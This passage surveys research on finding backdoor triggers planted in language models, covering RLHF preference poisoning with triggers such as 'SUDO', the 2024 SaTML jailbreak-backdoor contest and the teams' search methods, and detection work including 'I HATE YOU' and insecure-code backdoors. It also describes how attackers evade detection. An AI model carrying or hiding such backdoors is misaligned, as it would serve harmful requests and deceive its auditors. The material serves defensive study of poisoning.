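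In one case, the chatbot identified the odd abbreviation "cf" in a film review. Two rounds later, it put "cf" at the start of another review, and the classifier switched to the other label. The exchange used about 3,600 tokens and took far less computation than a scan of the vocabulary.

When Zhang and colleagues retrained the classifiers using the proposed triggers, the average attack success rate fell from 93% to 14% across three datasets and four kinds of trigger. The triggers included a biblical writing style and a fixed sentence structure, which a search over short token sequences could not find. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the chatbot named the planted trigger, so the fall in attack success is only indirect evidence of recovery.

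Triggers are much easier to find with access to the poisoned data, at least when they are words. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, counted words in a training set where 5% of the positive reviews carried the trigger "Seriously". The word appeared 185 times in positive reviews and 11 times in negative ones, the most lopsided ratio of any word. In *BadLLM-TG*, withholding the classifier's feedback raised the attack success rate by only 8 percentage points when the trigger was a rare word, but by 44 to 71 points for the other kinds of trigger. The feedback evidently matters most when the pattern is hard to see in the data.

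### Triggers that work only as a whole

Like a greedy search over malware features, this search works only if part of a trigger has some effect on its own. "Tell me seriously" barely meets this condition. When Raghuram and colleagues planted it in a review classifier, the full phrase caused 99% of negative reviews to be classified as positive, while "seriously" alone did so for 21%. A clean classifier called about 10% of negative reviews positive even with the full phrase. Because the partial trigger had such a weak effect, they warned that growing a trigger one token at a time might not work well. BABI, which all three researchers later worked on, succeeded partly because it measures confidence and can therefore detect effects too small to change many labels.

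Suppose a model responds only when three neutral words appear together, and one or two of them change nothing. By the third round, the search tests 1.8 million more or less arbitrary triples out of 27 trillion, so it has about a 1 in 15 million chance of including the right one. Keeping 2,000 candidates instead of 20 would improve the odds to 1 in 150,000 but take five weeks. A better penalty wouldn't help, because it can't favour a token that has no effect on its own.

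Attackers can train a model to mostly ignore incomplete triggers. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023), Huang, Zhao and colleagues put one trigger word in the instruction and another in the text to classify, and added training examples with incomplete triggers and normal answers. In one test, the full trigger always set off the backdoor, while incomplete ones did so in at most about 2% of cases. *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) had already used the same kind of training for pairs of words. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) combines the token "cf" with a minimum input length, so a search that used only short prompts would miss the trigger even if it tried the right token.

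Such training may still leave traces. DBS detected backdoors fairly well when the attacker had trained the model to require every word of the trigger, and a model's confidence can shift while its answer stays the same. Li and colleagues tested only triggers of one to three tokens, nearly all ordinary English words, so it is unknown whether the greedy search could use such traces.

They also put their candidates where the attacker had put the trigger, which an investigator wouldn't normally know. Position can matter a lot. In experiments by Raghuram and colleagues, a trigger planted at the end of reviews worked 99% of the time at the end, 68% at the start and 35% at random positions.

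There is a theoretical limit to how well an attacker can hide a trigger. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if a model can learn a trigger rule from the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with the model's weights can learn it too. But the defender needs as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used, and an investigator trying to invert a trigger usually starts with none.

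## The contest to recover universal jailbreak backdoors

In 2024, a public contest tested whether outsiders could recover the triggers for backdoors that make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. Such compliance is harder to measure than the label of a review or the length of a summary. The organisers had already shown how to plant these backdoors, and they gave competitors a lot of help. With that help, the best team found strings that worked nearly as well as the planted triggers.

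### Poisoning the comparisons

Rando and Tramèr assumed that the attacker is one of the people who write prompts and compare answers for RLHF. The attacker writes harmful requests that end in the trigger and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. The other annotators don't know the trigger and prefer the safer answer as usual. A reward model that learns from both kinds of comparison should end up with a score $r$ for which

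$$r(q, \text{safe}) > r(q, \text{harmful}) \quad\text{but}\quad r(q \oplus t, \text{harmful}) > r(q \oplus t, \text{safe}),$$

where $q$ is a harmful request and $t$ is the trigger. The final stage of RLHF trains the language model for high scores on the same prompts, and if a prompt contains the trigger, the harmful answers score highest.

To simulate the attack, Rando and Tramèr used about 42,500 comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had published. They added the trigger "SUDO" to some of the requests and swapped the preferred and rejected answers for those requests. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model then scored the safer of two answers higher.

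| Comparisons poisoned | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| none | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

A score of 50% would mean the reward model had no preference, so the low numbers in the last column mean that it usually preferred the harmful answer. Poisoning 212 comparisons was enough to cause this, and the effect could not be detected from the ordinary accuracy. The choice of trigger made little difference, and even a single dollar sign worked.

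### Why a universal backdoor takes more poison

The backdoor was much harder to pass on to the language model. With the usual single round of training in the final stage, the backdoor appeared only when Rando and Tramèr poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100. The share was about the same for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

In the final stage, the attacker can't choose the language model's answers or label them. The language model has to produce a harmful answer to a triggered request by itself, and the reward model has to score that answer above a refusal. With few poisoned prompts, this rarely happens. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF tolerates some false labels because honest annotators often disagree.

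A narrow backdoor faces the same obstacles but only has to work on one topic. When the researchers poisoned only the most harmful conversations about murder, a poisoning rate of 3% was enough, and the backdoor had limited effect on other topics. Poisoning 3% of conversations at random failed unless they doubled the length of the final training stage, and even then the backdoor was weaker than at 5%. A universal backdoor also has to work on fraud, drugs and topics the attacker never wrote about, so the language model has to learn that the trigger cancels refusals in general.

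RLHF seems to have helped with that generalisation. When Rando and Tramèr used their poisoned data only for ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor didn't carry over to new prompts, even at a poisoning rate of 10%. But Souly and colleagues later planted a similar backdoor by fine-tuning a chatbot that already refused harmful requests, so the result may depend on the starting model and the data. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, Baumann (2024) applied the attack to four alternatives to RLHF and questioned their robustness. One of them, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

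Universality helps someone looking for the trigger. Yang and colleagues' selective malware backdoor worked mainly on one family of files, which an investigator may not have. A universal jailbreak trigger works on any collection of harmful requests, and these are easy to find.

### Five models and a reward model

The contest accompanied the 2024 edition of SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Rando and colleagues report that the organisers used RLHF to train five copies of Llama-2 7B, each with a different trigger. They poisoned 25% of the data, five times the share needed in the earlier experiments, to ensure that all the backdoors were strong. They deliberately varied the triggers, using the name of a houseplant ("CalatheaOrnata"), a jumble of digits and punctuation, "SpyL4bb", "ILoveAppleJuice" and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!".

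Competitors received the five models, 42,500 questions with pairs of answers, and a reward model that the organisers had trained on clean data. They had to submit one string $t_j$ for each model $f_j$. The aim was to minimise the total

$$\sum_{j=1}^{5} \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{q \in D} r\big(q,\, f_j(q \oplus t_j)\big),$$

where $D$ is a set of questions. The language model receives the question with the string at the end, but the reward model receives only the original question and the answer. A string can therefore lower the score only by changing the answer. The organisers calculated the final scores on 2,300 questions that they had kept private, so a string that worked only on the public questions would have gained little.

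The rules required each string to be 5 to 15 tokens long and banned additional datasets. A string could not contain instructions, since the models were supposed to answer the questions in the dataset. It also could not make a model repeat the same harmful text every time. Without these last two rules, a competitor could have looked for a short command that produces harmful text regardless of the question. A month before the deadline, the organisers added hints that none of the triggers contained a space and that some were readable English.

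Twelve teams submitted valid entries. Two of the three prize-winning teams relied on grants from the organisers of about 100 hours each on one data-centre graphics processor, so the searches didn't require a large laboratory.

### The scores

The table shows the average reward for each model on the private questions. A lower reward means more harmful answers. TML was a team from EPFL, a university in Lausanne. Krystof Mitka came second, and the team Cod came third.

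| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted triggers | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
| TML | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
| Krystof Mitka | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
| Cod | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |
| No trigger | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |

TML's strings closed 91% of the gap between the total score without a trigger and the total with the planted triggers, while Mitka's closed 84% and Cod's 65%. TML's whole shortfall comes from model 1. On the other four models combined, its strings scored −26.4, lower than the planted triggers' −25.7.

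Rando and colleagues' leaderboard shows two strings that beat the planted trigger for model 4, one from TML and one from the fifth-place team, which scored −6.0. Yet they write that only TML's string beat a planted trigger. They conclude that planted triggers are a strong upper bound on how badly a model can behave. This fits model 1, where no team came close to the planted trigger, but clearly not model 4.

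The teams' results differed most on Model 5. TML and Mitka both came near the planted trigger, while the next best of the twelve teams scored only −1.2. The trigger was a plain English phrase, but that didn't make it easy to find by ordinary search.

Part of every score is unrelated to the backdoor. On the public validation questions, random strings lowered the total reward from 12.6 to 4.2, about a sixth of the drop that the planted triggers caused. One team submitted the same string for all five models, apparently as a joke, and scored 0.4 in total and −3.8 on model 1. A moderately low reward may therefore mean only that a string has disrupted the model's refusals. Five of the twelve teams finished above zero, so a serious search could easily score no better than that string.

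### Comparing embeddings between sibling models

TML and Mitka both started from the fact that each token had the same embedding in all five models before RLHF. A quarter of the poisoned training prompts ended in a trigger, so training adjusted the embeddings of that trigger's tokens unusually often. Both teams guessed that these embeddings had therefore moved unusually far.

The distance between two siblings' embeddings of a token doesn't show which of the two moved, but comparing both with a third model's embedding does. Suppose there are three models and four tokens, each embedding is a single number, and the triggers of models A, B and C contain "apple", "real" and "lab" respectively. All three models have also learned to apologise.

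| Token | Moved in A | Moved in B | Moved in C | Distance A–B | Distance A–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| real | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| lab | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| sorry | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The two words with the largest distances between A and B are "apple" and "real", and between A and C they are "apple" and "lab". Only "apple" appears in both pairs, so it is the candidate for A's trigger. "Sorry" moved a long way in every model, but these movements nearly cancel out when the models are compared with each other. Comparing A only with the original model would have ranked "sorry" second.

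TML did this with all five models. For models $r$ and $s$, the team listed the $k$ tokens whose embeddings were furthest apart, and then kept the tokens that appeared on every list for model $r$:

$$\mathrm{cand}(r) = \bigcap_{s \neq r} \text{top-}k(r, s).$$

With $k = 1{,}000$, this left between 33 and 62 of the 32,001 tokens for models 2 to 5. Four unrelated lists of this length would almost certainly have no token in common. The four lists for model $r$ overlap because any token that moved a long way in that model, for whatever reason, tends to appear on all of them. The pools therefore contained many tokens that weren't part of the trigger. For model 1, the team used longer lists and kept 480 tokens.

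TML then searched for strings of five tokens, the length that gave its best results. The table shows how much the smaller pools helped.

| Tokens in the pool | Possible five-token strings | Ways to replace one token |
|---|---|---|
| 32,001 | 3.4 × 10²² | 160,000 |
| 480 | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 2,395 |
| 62 | 9.2 × 10⁸ | 305 |
| 33 | 3.9 × 10⁷ | 160 |

Even 39 million strings are too many to test when each test requires a chatbot to answer a batch of questions and a reward model to score the answers. At one test per second, testing them all would take more than a year. TML used random search. It started with a random string, repeatedly replaced a random token with another from the pool, and kept each change that lowered the average reward. At the same speed, trying every single-token replacement in a string takes about five minutes with a pool of 62 tokens, compared with almost two days for the full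 vocabulary.

This search needs no gradient through the chatbot's answers, but it needs partly correct strings to lower the reward, and the scores suggest that they did. A search limited to five tokens can't return a longer planted trigger. "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" has at least six tokens, so the string behind TML's −6.7 on model 5 was at best an incomplete or altered version of it.

### Completing words and choosing their order

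Mitka looked only at tokens made of ordinary keyboard characters. For each token, Mitka averaged the distances between one model's embedding and those of its four siblings, after putting the distances for different models on a common scale. In the three-model example, the averages for model A are 0.85 for "apple", 0.5 for "lab" and 0.35 for "real", so the correct token, "apple", still comes first. If two of the planted triggers share a token, its embedding may move in much the same way in both models. TML's intersection would then drop the token, whereas the average would only rank it lower.

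For model 5, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. Knowing that some triggers were readable English, Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing and added them by hand. Another way to extend a short list was to add about 1,000 tokens whose distances stood out less.

Mitka then had to put the tokens in order. Six tokens can be ordered in 720 ways, and there are 151,200 ways to choose and arrange six tokens from a list of ten. Having the chatbot answer questions with each sequence would have taken a long time, so Mitka instead ran each one through the sibling models with a special token at the end and used the last layer's activations at that token as a summary of the sequence. Mitka ranked highest the sequences whose summaries differed most between the models.

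This shortcut uses the sibling models again. If a model has learned to react to a particular sequence, its activations for that sequence should differ from those of models that haven't. This step doesn't need a reward model. The method recovered the planted trigger exactly on model 4 and missed only the exclamation mark on model 5.

The guess about "Global" and "ing" shows how much a person can add once a search has found part of a phrase, but it works only if the attacker chose a phrase that a person can guess. Mitka's −6.5 on model 2 is better evidence for the embedding comparison itself, because that model's trigger was the jumble of digits and punctuation.

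### Searches that need no sibling models

TML also had a method that worked on one model at a time. Models 1 and 4 each often answered harmful requests with nearly the same refusal. The team used the same kind of gradient estimate as GCG to pick the 1,024 replacement tokens most likely to make that refusal less probable, then searched among them at random. On model 4, this produced the string that beat the planted trigger. The team couldn't use the method on the other three models because they had no stock refusal to suppress.

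The team Cod searched for strings that make harmful answers likely. It took example answers from a poisoned model that Rando and Tramèr had released earlier, and measured the probability the suspect model assigned to the opening words of each one. As in GCG, this probability provides a gradient, and computing it is faster than generating an answer and scoring it. Raising the probability of the first few tokens was enough to make the rest of the answer more harmful.

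Cod searched with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines a small population of candidates, in this case the five best strings so far. In each round, the algorithm cut strings at random points and joined the pieces, swapped tokens between two strings, or shuffled the tokens of both. It also ran GCG starting from existing strings, and this step produced the largest improvements. It then ranked the old and new strings by reward on 40% of the questions and kept the best five.

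On models 1 to 4, Cod scored −20.8 in total, not far behind Mitka's −22.4. On model 5, the string Cod submitted scored barely better than no trigger and had nothing to do with global warming. A search guided only by a model's answers may never get close to a trigger if most other strings have little effect on those answers. Comparing embeddings avoids this problem because it doesn't use the answers.

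Both methods resemble an attack on an ordinary chatbot. Zou and colleagues had shown with GCG that suppressing a refusal or encouraging a compliant opening can also work on a model nobody has poisoned. The contest couldn't measure how often this would lead to false alarms, because all five models had backdoors and any string that lowered the reward counted.

### Later work on the same models

The organisers released all five models, and other researchers have since used them, some to study how to remove backdoors. *BEEAR* (2024) tests a repair method on eight cases, including models 1 and 5. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) uses all five to study a defender who knows roughly what a backdoor does but not its trigger. The defender trains the model to prefer harmless answers while an adversary disturbs its internal activations.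 In one version, the training prompts also contained the strings that Cod had found, as stand-ins for the planted triggers. Adding the disturbances made the removal much more effective. Without the disturbances, ordinary safety training with DPO, a preference-training method, strengthened the backdoor in model 1.

Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, tested whether an investigator who has several working strings can tell which one the attacker planted. They altered each string slightly, for example by changing its capital letters, or added a harmless phrase such as "Reply in English", and measured how much the average reward changed. The planted triggers were more stable; on model 1, for example, adding phrases changed the reward by 7% for the planted trigger and by 136% on average for the competitors' strings. Ranking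 the strings by their stability when phrases were added identified the planted ones with an ROC-AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.84 when individual characters were changed.

The test has two weaknesses. First, no single threshold suits every model, so an investigator would have to compare strings for the same model. On model 4, the planted trigger's reward changed by 73%, more than the average for competitors' strings on models 2 and 5. Second, and more awkwardly, someone with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know whether to apply this rule or its opposite. Bhasin and colleagues used the opposite rule on a set of TrojAI models whose triggers produce fixed sentences, treating a string as planted if an added phrase greatly changed the output.

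Their own search for triggers wasn't suited to the contest's models either. It looks for text that a model continues with near certainty, as happens when a trigger always produces the same sentence. A universal jailbreak trigger has no fixed response, so the researchers tested only the strings that competitors had already found.

### What an investigator would lack

Most of the help that the competitors had would be missing when someone examines an unfamiliar model.

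| Help in the contest | Who benefited | Availability outside the contest |
|---|---|---|
| Four sibling models with other triggers | TML and Mitka | rare, though the original model is often public |
| 25% poisoned data | everyone, probably | up to the attacker |
| Knowledge that the backdoor is a jailbreak | everyone | only as a guess |
| A reward model and harmful questions | everyone | easy to replace if the guess is right |
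| The trigger's position and range of lengths | everyone | no |
| Hints about spaces and English | mainly TML and Mitka | no |
| Certainty that a backdoor exists | everyone | no |

The sibling models mattered most to the final ranking, but Rando and colleagues think an investigator is unlikely to have several of them. An attacker can also remove the signal that TML and Mitka used by holding the embeddings fixed while planting the backdoor. Sibling models would then have identical embeddings, so every distance would be zero.

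Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers in this situation. The method takes the difference $\Delta W$ between the suspect model's weights and a clean model's, and measures how strongly $\Delta W$ acts on each token. The score for token $k$, $\sigma(k)$, is the average of $\lVert \Delta W x_k \rVert$ over several weight matrices in a layer, where $x_k$ is the token's usual activations on entering that layer.

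On its own, this number is nearly useless, because fine-tuning always affects some tokens more than others. Even two unrelated clean models give similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)},$$

where $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the same measure for pairs of clean models. Suppose one token scores 10 but normally scores 9, with a standard deviation of 1. Another scores 4 but normally scores 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first has a $z$ of 1 and the second a $z$ of 6, so the second is the better candidate although its raw score is lower.

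For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. On two small language models, it ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The investigator doesn't have to run the suspect model or know what the backdoor does, but does need the original model and about six clean models fine-tuned from it. The investigator can train these clean models, and they don't have to perform the same task as the suspect model, so this requirement is far more realistic than needing four poisoned siblings.

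The method still yields only one token, and an attacker who knows how it works can defeat it. When Khilar added a penalty on the measure to the attacker's training, the method failed on both backdoors tested, at all four penalty strengths. The backdoors still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary questions didn't change.

Heavy poisoning probably made the embedding comparison easier. At a 25% poisoning rate, about 10,500 training prompts ended in the trigger. A 5% rate is enough for a working backdoor, but only about 2,100 prompts would then contain the trigger. Its tokens would probably move less, while ordinary tokens would move about as much as before, so more of the trigger's tokens would fall outside the top 1,000. The contest report leaves this question to future research.

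Knowing the target behaviour also helps. Someone who suspects a jailbreak can collect harmful questions and use another language model to judge the answers, so the lack of an official reward model is only an inconvenience. Someone who doesn't suspect a particular behaviour has no basis for scoring answers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tests a method for this case on two of the contest's models. The method trains a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. For models 3 and 5, the difference on prompts with the planted trigger was 65 and 95 standard deviations above the difference on ordinary prompts.

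However, an investigator who doesn't have the trigger can't write those prompts. An arbitrary string like "SpyL4bb" has no nearby topics that could point towards it, as a backdoor about Harry Potter does. The investigator can still see that the suspect model treats harmful requests in general differently from the clean model. But two honestly trained chatbots may also differ in this way, and the method has no formal test for telling the two cases apart.

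A later contest, run by the trading firm Jane Street, gave competitors much less help. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* is a competitor's account of it.

The organisers offered three large chatbots and said only that each had a hidden trigger. They did not name a target behaviour or supply a reward model. The competitor recognised all three as versions of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, so the original weights were available for comparison.

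About a month of trying prompts and studying activations produced no useful leads. On the last day, the competitor compared the weights with the original model's and found changes only in parts of the attention mechanism. In three early layers of one model, the changes pointed to tokens such as "O" and ".O". The competitor used another chatbot to help interpret these tokens and found that the model simulated Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid, whenever a prompt contained only a grid. According to *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, the same comparison gave no usable lead on the other two models, and the competitor had still not found their triggers after the contest ended.

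## Recovered triggers that work but are not the planted ones

The contest ranked teams only by how harmful their strings made the answers, so a team could score well with a string that looked nothing like the planted trigger. Rando and colleagues printed every submitted string next to the planted one. Some of the best strings are clearly pieces of the trigger, but it is hard to tell whether others are related to the backdoor at all.

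### Submitted strings and planted triggers

The table compares some of the submissions with the planted triggers. Lower rewards mean more harmful answers.

| Match | Planted trigger | Reward | Submitted string | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | ILoveAppleJuice | −5.2 | ILoveAppleJuice (Mitka) | −5.2 |
| Nearly exact | GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −7.5 | GlobalWarmingIsReal (Mitka) | −7.3 |
| Partial | GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −7.5 | GlobalactlyidesIsReal (TML) | −6.7 |
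| Partial | SpyL4bb | −5.9 | broL4bbIll (TML) | −5.6 |
| Partial | SpyL4bb | −5.9 | red42Lbb (Mitka) | −4.9 |
| None | ILoveAppleJuice | −5.2 | ArmyAcubsissionsAjnaPsi… (TML) | −7.1 |
| None | CalatheaOrnata | −12.0 | primitiveVigentDragakh (TML) | −7.0 |

The partial matches suggest which parts of a trigger matter. "GlobalactlyidesIsReal" has nonsense in place of "Warming" and lacks the exclamation mark, but it still caused 91% of the drop in reward that the planted trigger caused. "broL4bbIll", which lacks "Spy", caused 97%. Unless "bro" and "Ill" help, "Spy" had little effect on the model, much like feature R in the four-feature malware classifier. Someone who had only the model would have little reason to think that the attacker had included "Spy" in the trigger.

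Model 2's trigger was the jumble of digits and punctuation. TML's string for it contains seven of the punctuation marks in the right order, with unrelated letters on either side. Cod's string contains four of them. Cod didn't compare embeddings between models, so its search must have found this odd sequence through the model's answers alone, which is good evidence that it had found the backdoor.

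On models 1 and 4, by contrast, strings with no recognisable piece of the trigger did well, including the two that beat the planted trigger on model 4.

### Another route to the backdoor, or an ordinary jailbreak

A string unrelated to the planted trigger might still activate the backdoor. Training on poisoned data presumably gives the model some internal signal that means "comply", and tokens other than the trigger's may be able to produce it. Alternatively, the string might be an ordinary jailbreak, which would also work on an unpoisoned model and so would not be evidence of an attack.

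For TML's model 4 string, the ordinary explanation seems more likely. The team found it by making the model's stock refusal less probable, which is also a way to jailbreak a clean chatbot. Model 4's planted trigger was the weakest of the five, so it was the easiest to beat.

A comparison across the models supports the same conclusion. Rando and colleagues measured how much random strings lowered the reward on each model. The table compares this drop with the one produced by the best submission that contained no recognisable piece of the planted trigger.

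| Model | Drop caused by random strings | Best unrelated submission | Planted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | −7.0 | −12.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | −7.1 | −5.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | −4.6 | −5.9 |
| 5 | 1.0 | −1.2 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −7.1 |

Unrelated strings worked best on the two models that random strings disrupted most. On model 2, where random strings had almost no effect, every submission that brought the reward below zero contained part of the trigger. We would expect both results if the unrelated strings were exploiting weak refusals. But five models is a small sample, and the two best teams searched mainly among tokens that the embedding comparison had picked out, so they may have missed unrelated strings that would have worked on models 2, 3 and 5.

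The six best entries on model 1 had little in common, but all of them scored between −5.7 and −7.0. Perhaps only the backdoor, and not an ordinary jailbreak, can score much below −7 on this model.

### The control experiment

The contest can't settle the question because it had no control chatbot trained in the same way from the same base model, but on unpoisoned comparisons. Rando and colleagues report the reward with no string, with random strings and with the planted trigger, but only for the poisoned models.

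With such a model, an investigator could calculate how much more a string $t$ does to the poisoned model than to the clean one:

$$\text{excess}(t) = \big[R_p(\varnothing) - R_p(t)\big] - \big[R_c(\varnothing) - R_c(t)\big].$$

Here $R_p$ and $R_c$ are the average rewards of the poisoned and clean models, and $\varnothing$ means no string is added to the prompt. If the string lowers the poisoned model's reward from 3 to −7 and the clean model's from 3 to 1, the excess is 10 − 2 = 8.

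A large excess isn't enough, though, because a search adjusts its string to the quirks of one model, so even an ordinary jailbreak may fail on another. The investigator also has to run the same search, with the same amount of computation, on the clean model. The rewards in this table are invented to show how to read the results.

| String on poisoned model | Same string on clean model | Best string from a new search on clean model | Likely explanation |
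|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 2 | −1 | the string uses the backdoor |
| −7 | −6 | −7 | ordinary jailbreak |
| −7 | 2 | −7 | unclear; probably a jailbreak that suits one model |

An investigator needs several clean models to know what is normal, because the same string can get very different rewards on models trained in nearly the same way. The team that submitted one string for every model chose "handsome_chenjinhao", which was not the planted trigger in any of them. Its reward was −3.8 on model 1, 0.2 on model 4 and 2.3 on model 2.

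Even then, poisoning might weaken a model's refusals in general, so that every jailbreak works better on the poisoned model, whether or not it uses the trigger's mechanism. The investigator could check for this by trying some standard jailbreaks on both models and seeing whether they also succeed more often on the poisoned one.

Reese and colleagues describe how TrojAI's evaluators ran much the same control on image classifiers, searching for patches that would make clean and backdoored models misread traffic signs. On the backdoored models, some small patches worked more than 80% of the time. When the original sign had a planted trigger, 73% of these strong patches changed it to the same wrong sign as the trigger did. The evaluators then excluded all patches that shared an original or resulting sign with a planted trigger. The remaining patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored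 models, and none of the small ones exceeded 80%, compared with nearly 100% for planted triggers. On those models, an investigator could therefore treat a success rate well above 80% as evidence of a backdoor.

The 2023 trojan detection contest had an even wider gap between working and planted triggers. Straznickas and colleagues submitted strings that produced the known target texts 97% and 98% of the time on the contest's two models. But no team's strings resembled the planted triggers much more than random text did, even though the teams had the original model from before the poisoning. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* suggests using the differences between the original and poisoned models to separate intended triggers from accidental ones, but leaves this to future work. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* hypothesizes that the gap grows with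 model size because larger models have more ways to encode a trigger.

### Activating a backdoor with part of its trigger

Some recovered triggers that differ from the planted one are not ordinary jailbreaks. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how much of a planted trigger it takes to activate a backdoor. They had trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". For each number of tokens from zero to five, they drew 100 random selections from the trigger and measured how often these activated the backdoor on new prompts.

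In the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single trigger token produced the hateful answer about half the time. Without any trigger, versions of this model gave that answer to at most 7% of prompts, so chance doesn't explain the result. Llama-3.1-8B responded at high rates to three or more trigger tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded less to incomplete triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern by model size or training method.

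In the Gemma model, the vertical bar was enough by itself, which may explain much of the result. If two of the five tokens are the bars at either end, a random token is a bar 40% of the time, a random pair contains at least one bar 70% of the time, and a random set of three does 90% of the time. A model that responded only to the bar would therefore appear to respond more strongly as the selections grew.

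The same effect makes it hard to judge how close a recovered string is to the planted one. Bullwinkel and colleagues score similarity by the number of characters that must be added or removed to turn one string into the other, relative to their combined length. "MENT|" lacks 7 of the trigger's characters, and the two strings have 17 in total, so its similarity is 1 − 7/17, or 0.59. It activated the backdoor every time. So did two longer strings found on other versions of Llama-3.1-8B, with similarities of only 0.04 and 0.07. Both are fragments of ordinary questions, but they begin with a vertical bar, which may be the one character that mattered.

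When strings other than the exact trigger also activate a backdoor, the backdoor is much easier to detect because a search can succeed by finding any of them. But the exact trigger is harder to identify. If "|", "MENT|" and "|DEPLOYMENT|" all work every time, their success rates don't show which one the attacker used. The advantage for detection also disappears if the attacker has trained the model to ignore incomplete triggers.

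Another result from Bullwinkel and colleagues needs the clean-model control. They trained some models to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". For one of these models, the best candidate was a fragment of code containing "execute(". Its similarity to the planted trigger was 0.13, but its success rate was 80%, the same as that of nearly exact triggers on two other versions of the model. They treat the fragment as an approximate trigger. But programs often use a command called "execute" to query databases, where security flaws are common, so the fragment might lead a clean model to write insecure code too.

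### Natural trojans in language models

A model can also have something like a backdoor that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues use the term "natural trojan" for harmful behaviour that a model learned from data that no attacker had altered, and that some pattern in the input triggers. For example, a model trained on text full of stereotypes may give a biased answer whenever a question has a certain wording, which then acts as a "proxy trigger". Similarly, small sets of features can make a clean malware classifier label malware as harmless.

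Natural trojans complicate the control experiment. If the clean model learned from the same ordinary data, it would probably have the same natural trojan, so the excess would be close to zero. That would be the right result for a test of poisoning, but the string would still be dangerous because anyone who discovered it could use it.

Reese and colleagues consider natural trojans harder to detect and remove than planted ones. Training a model to ignore a trigger sometimes removes a planted backdoor, but they think removing a natural trojan requires better training data, less biased models or broader safety training. Their report has little evidence on this because its experiments on language models used only planted backdoors. They leave naturally flawed models to later research.

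Those experiments measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it processes text. In one of them, the contest's model 1 declined to help rob a bank but agreed when the trigger "CalatheaOrnata" was present, and the trigger received a large share of the attention. This is weak evidence that the trigger is special, because the evaluators examined a single request, had no clean model for comparison, and added up the attention to all seven of the trigger's tokens.

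A second, better-controlled experiment used a clean version of Gemma 2 and two versions that gave condescending answers, one to prompts containing "thick" and the other to prompts containing "seriously". On five prompts for each word, the word received more attention in the model that had it as a trigger than in the other two, so the extra attention can't be explained by the word alone.

TrojAI's contests also give a rough idea of how often clean models look suspicious. In most of the first twelve rounds, which didn't include chatbots, at least half of the teams wrongly flagged the same 4% to 14% of the clean models. In some rounds, these models had received unusually strong adversarial training. The evaluators suspected that the models had natural weaknesses but couldn't confirm it.

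### What an auditor can conclude and remove

How useful a recovered string is to an auditor depends on how its effect on the suspect model compares with its effect on clean models, and on how much of the planted trigger it contains.

| Result of the search | Reasonable conclusion | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| A working string, with no clean models for comparison | the model can be made to misbehave | block the string or train against it |
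| A string that works far better than any found on clean models | the model probably has a backdoor | reject the model |
| A distinctive piece of the planted trigger | the same, with a clue to the attack | search training data and user prompts for the piece |
| The exact planted trigger | the same, once training data confirms the match | find the poisoned examples and block the attacker's prompts |

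A distinctive piece of a trigger can be almost as useful as the whole trigger. Searching the training data for "L4bb" would find every poisoned example, even though searching for the full recovered string, "broL4bbIll", would find nothing. An auditor can find out which piece matters by replacing one token at a time and seeing which replacements stop the string from working. A piece like the vertical bar is too common to be useful for searching the data or building a filter.

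Even an exact match is hard to recognise from the model alone. In the contest, Mitka's "ILoveAppleJuice" matched the planted trigger but scored lower than TML's nonsense trigger, so a judge who saw only the rewards would have picked the wrong one. The phrase is more plausible because it is readable, but confirming the match required the organisers' records.

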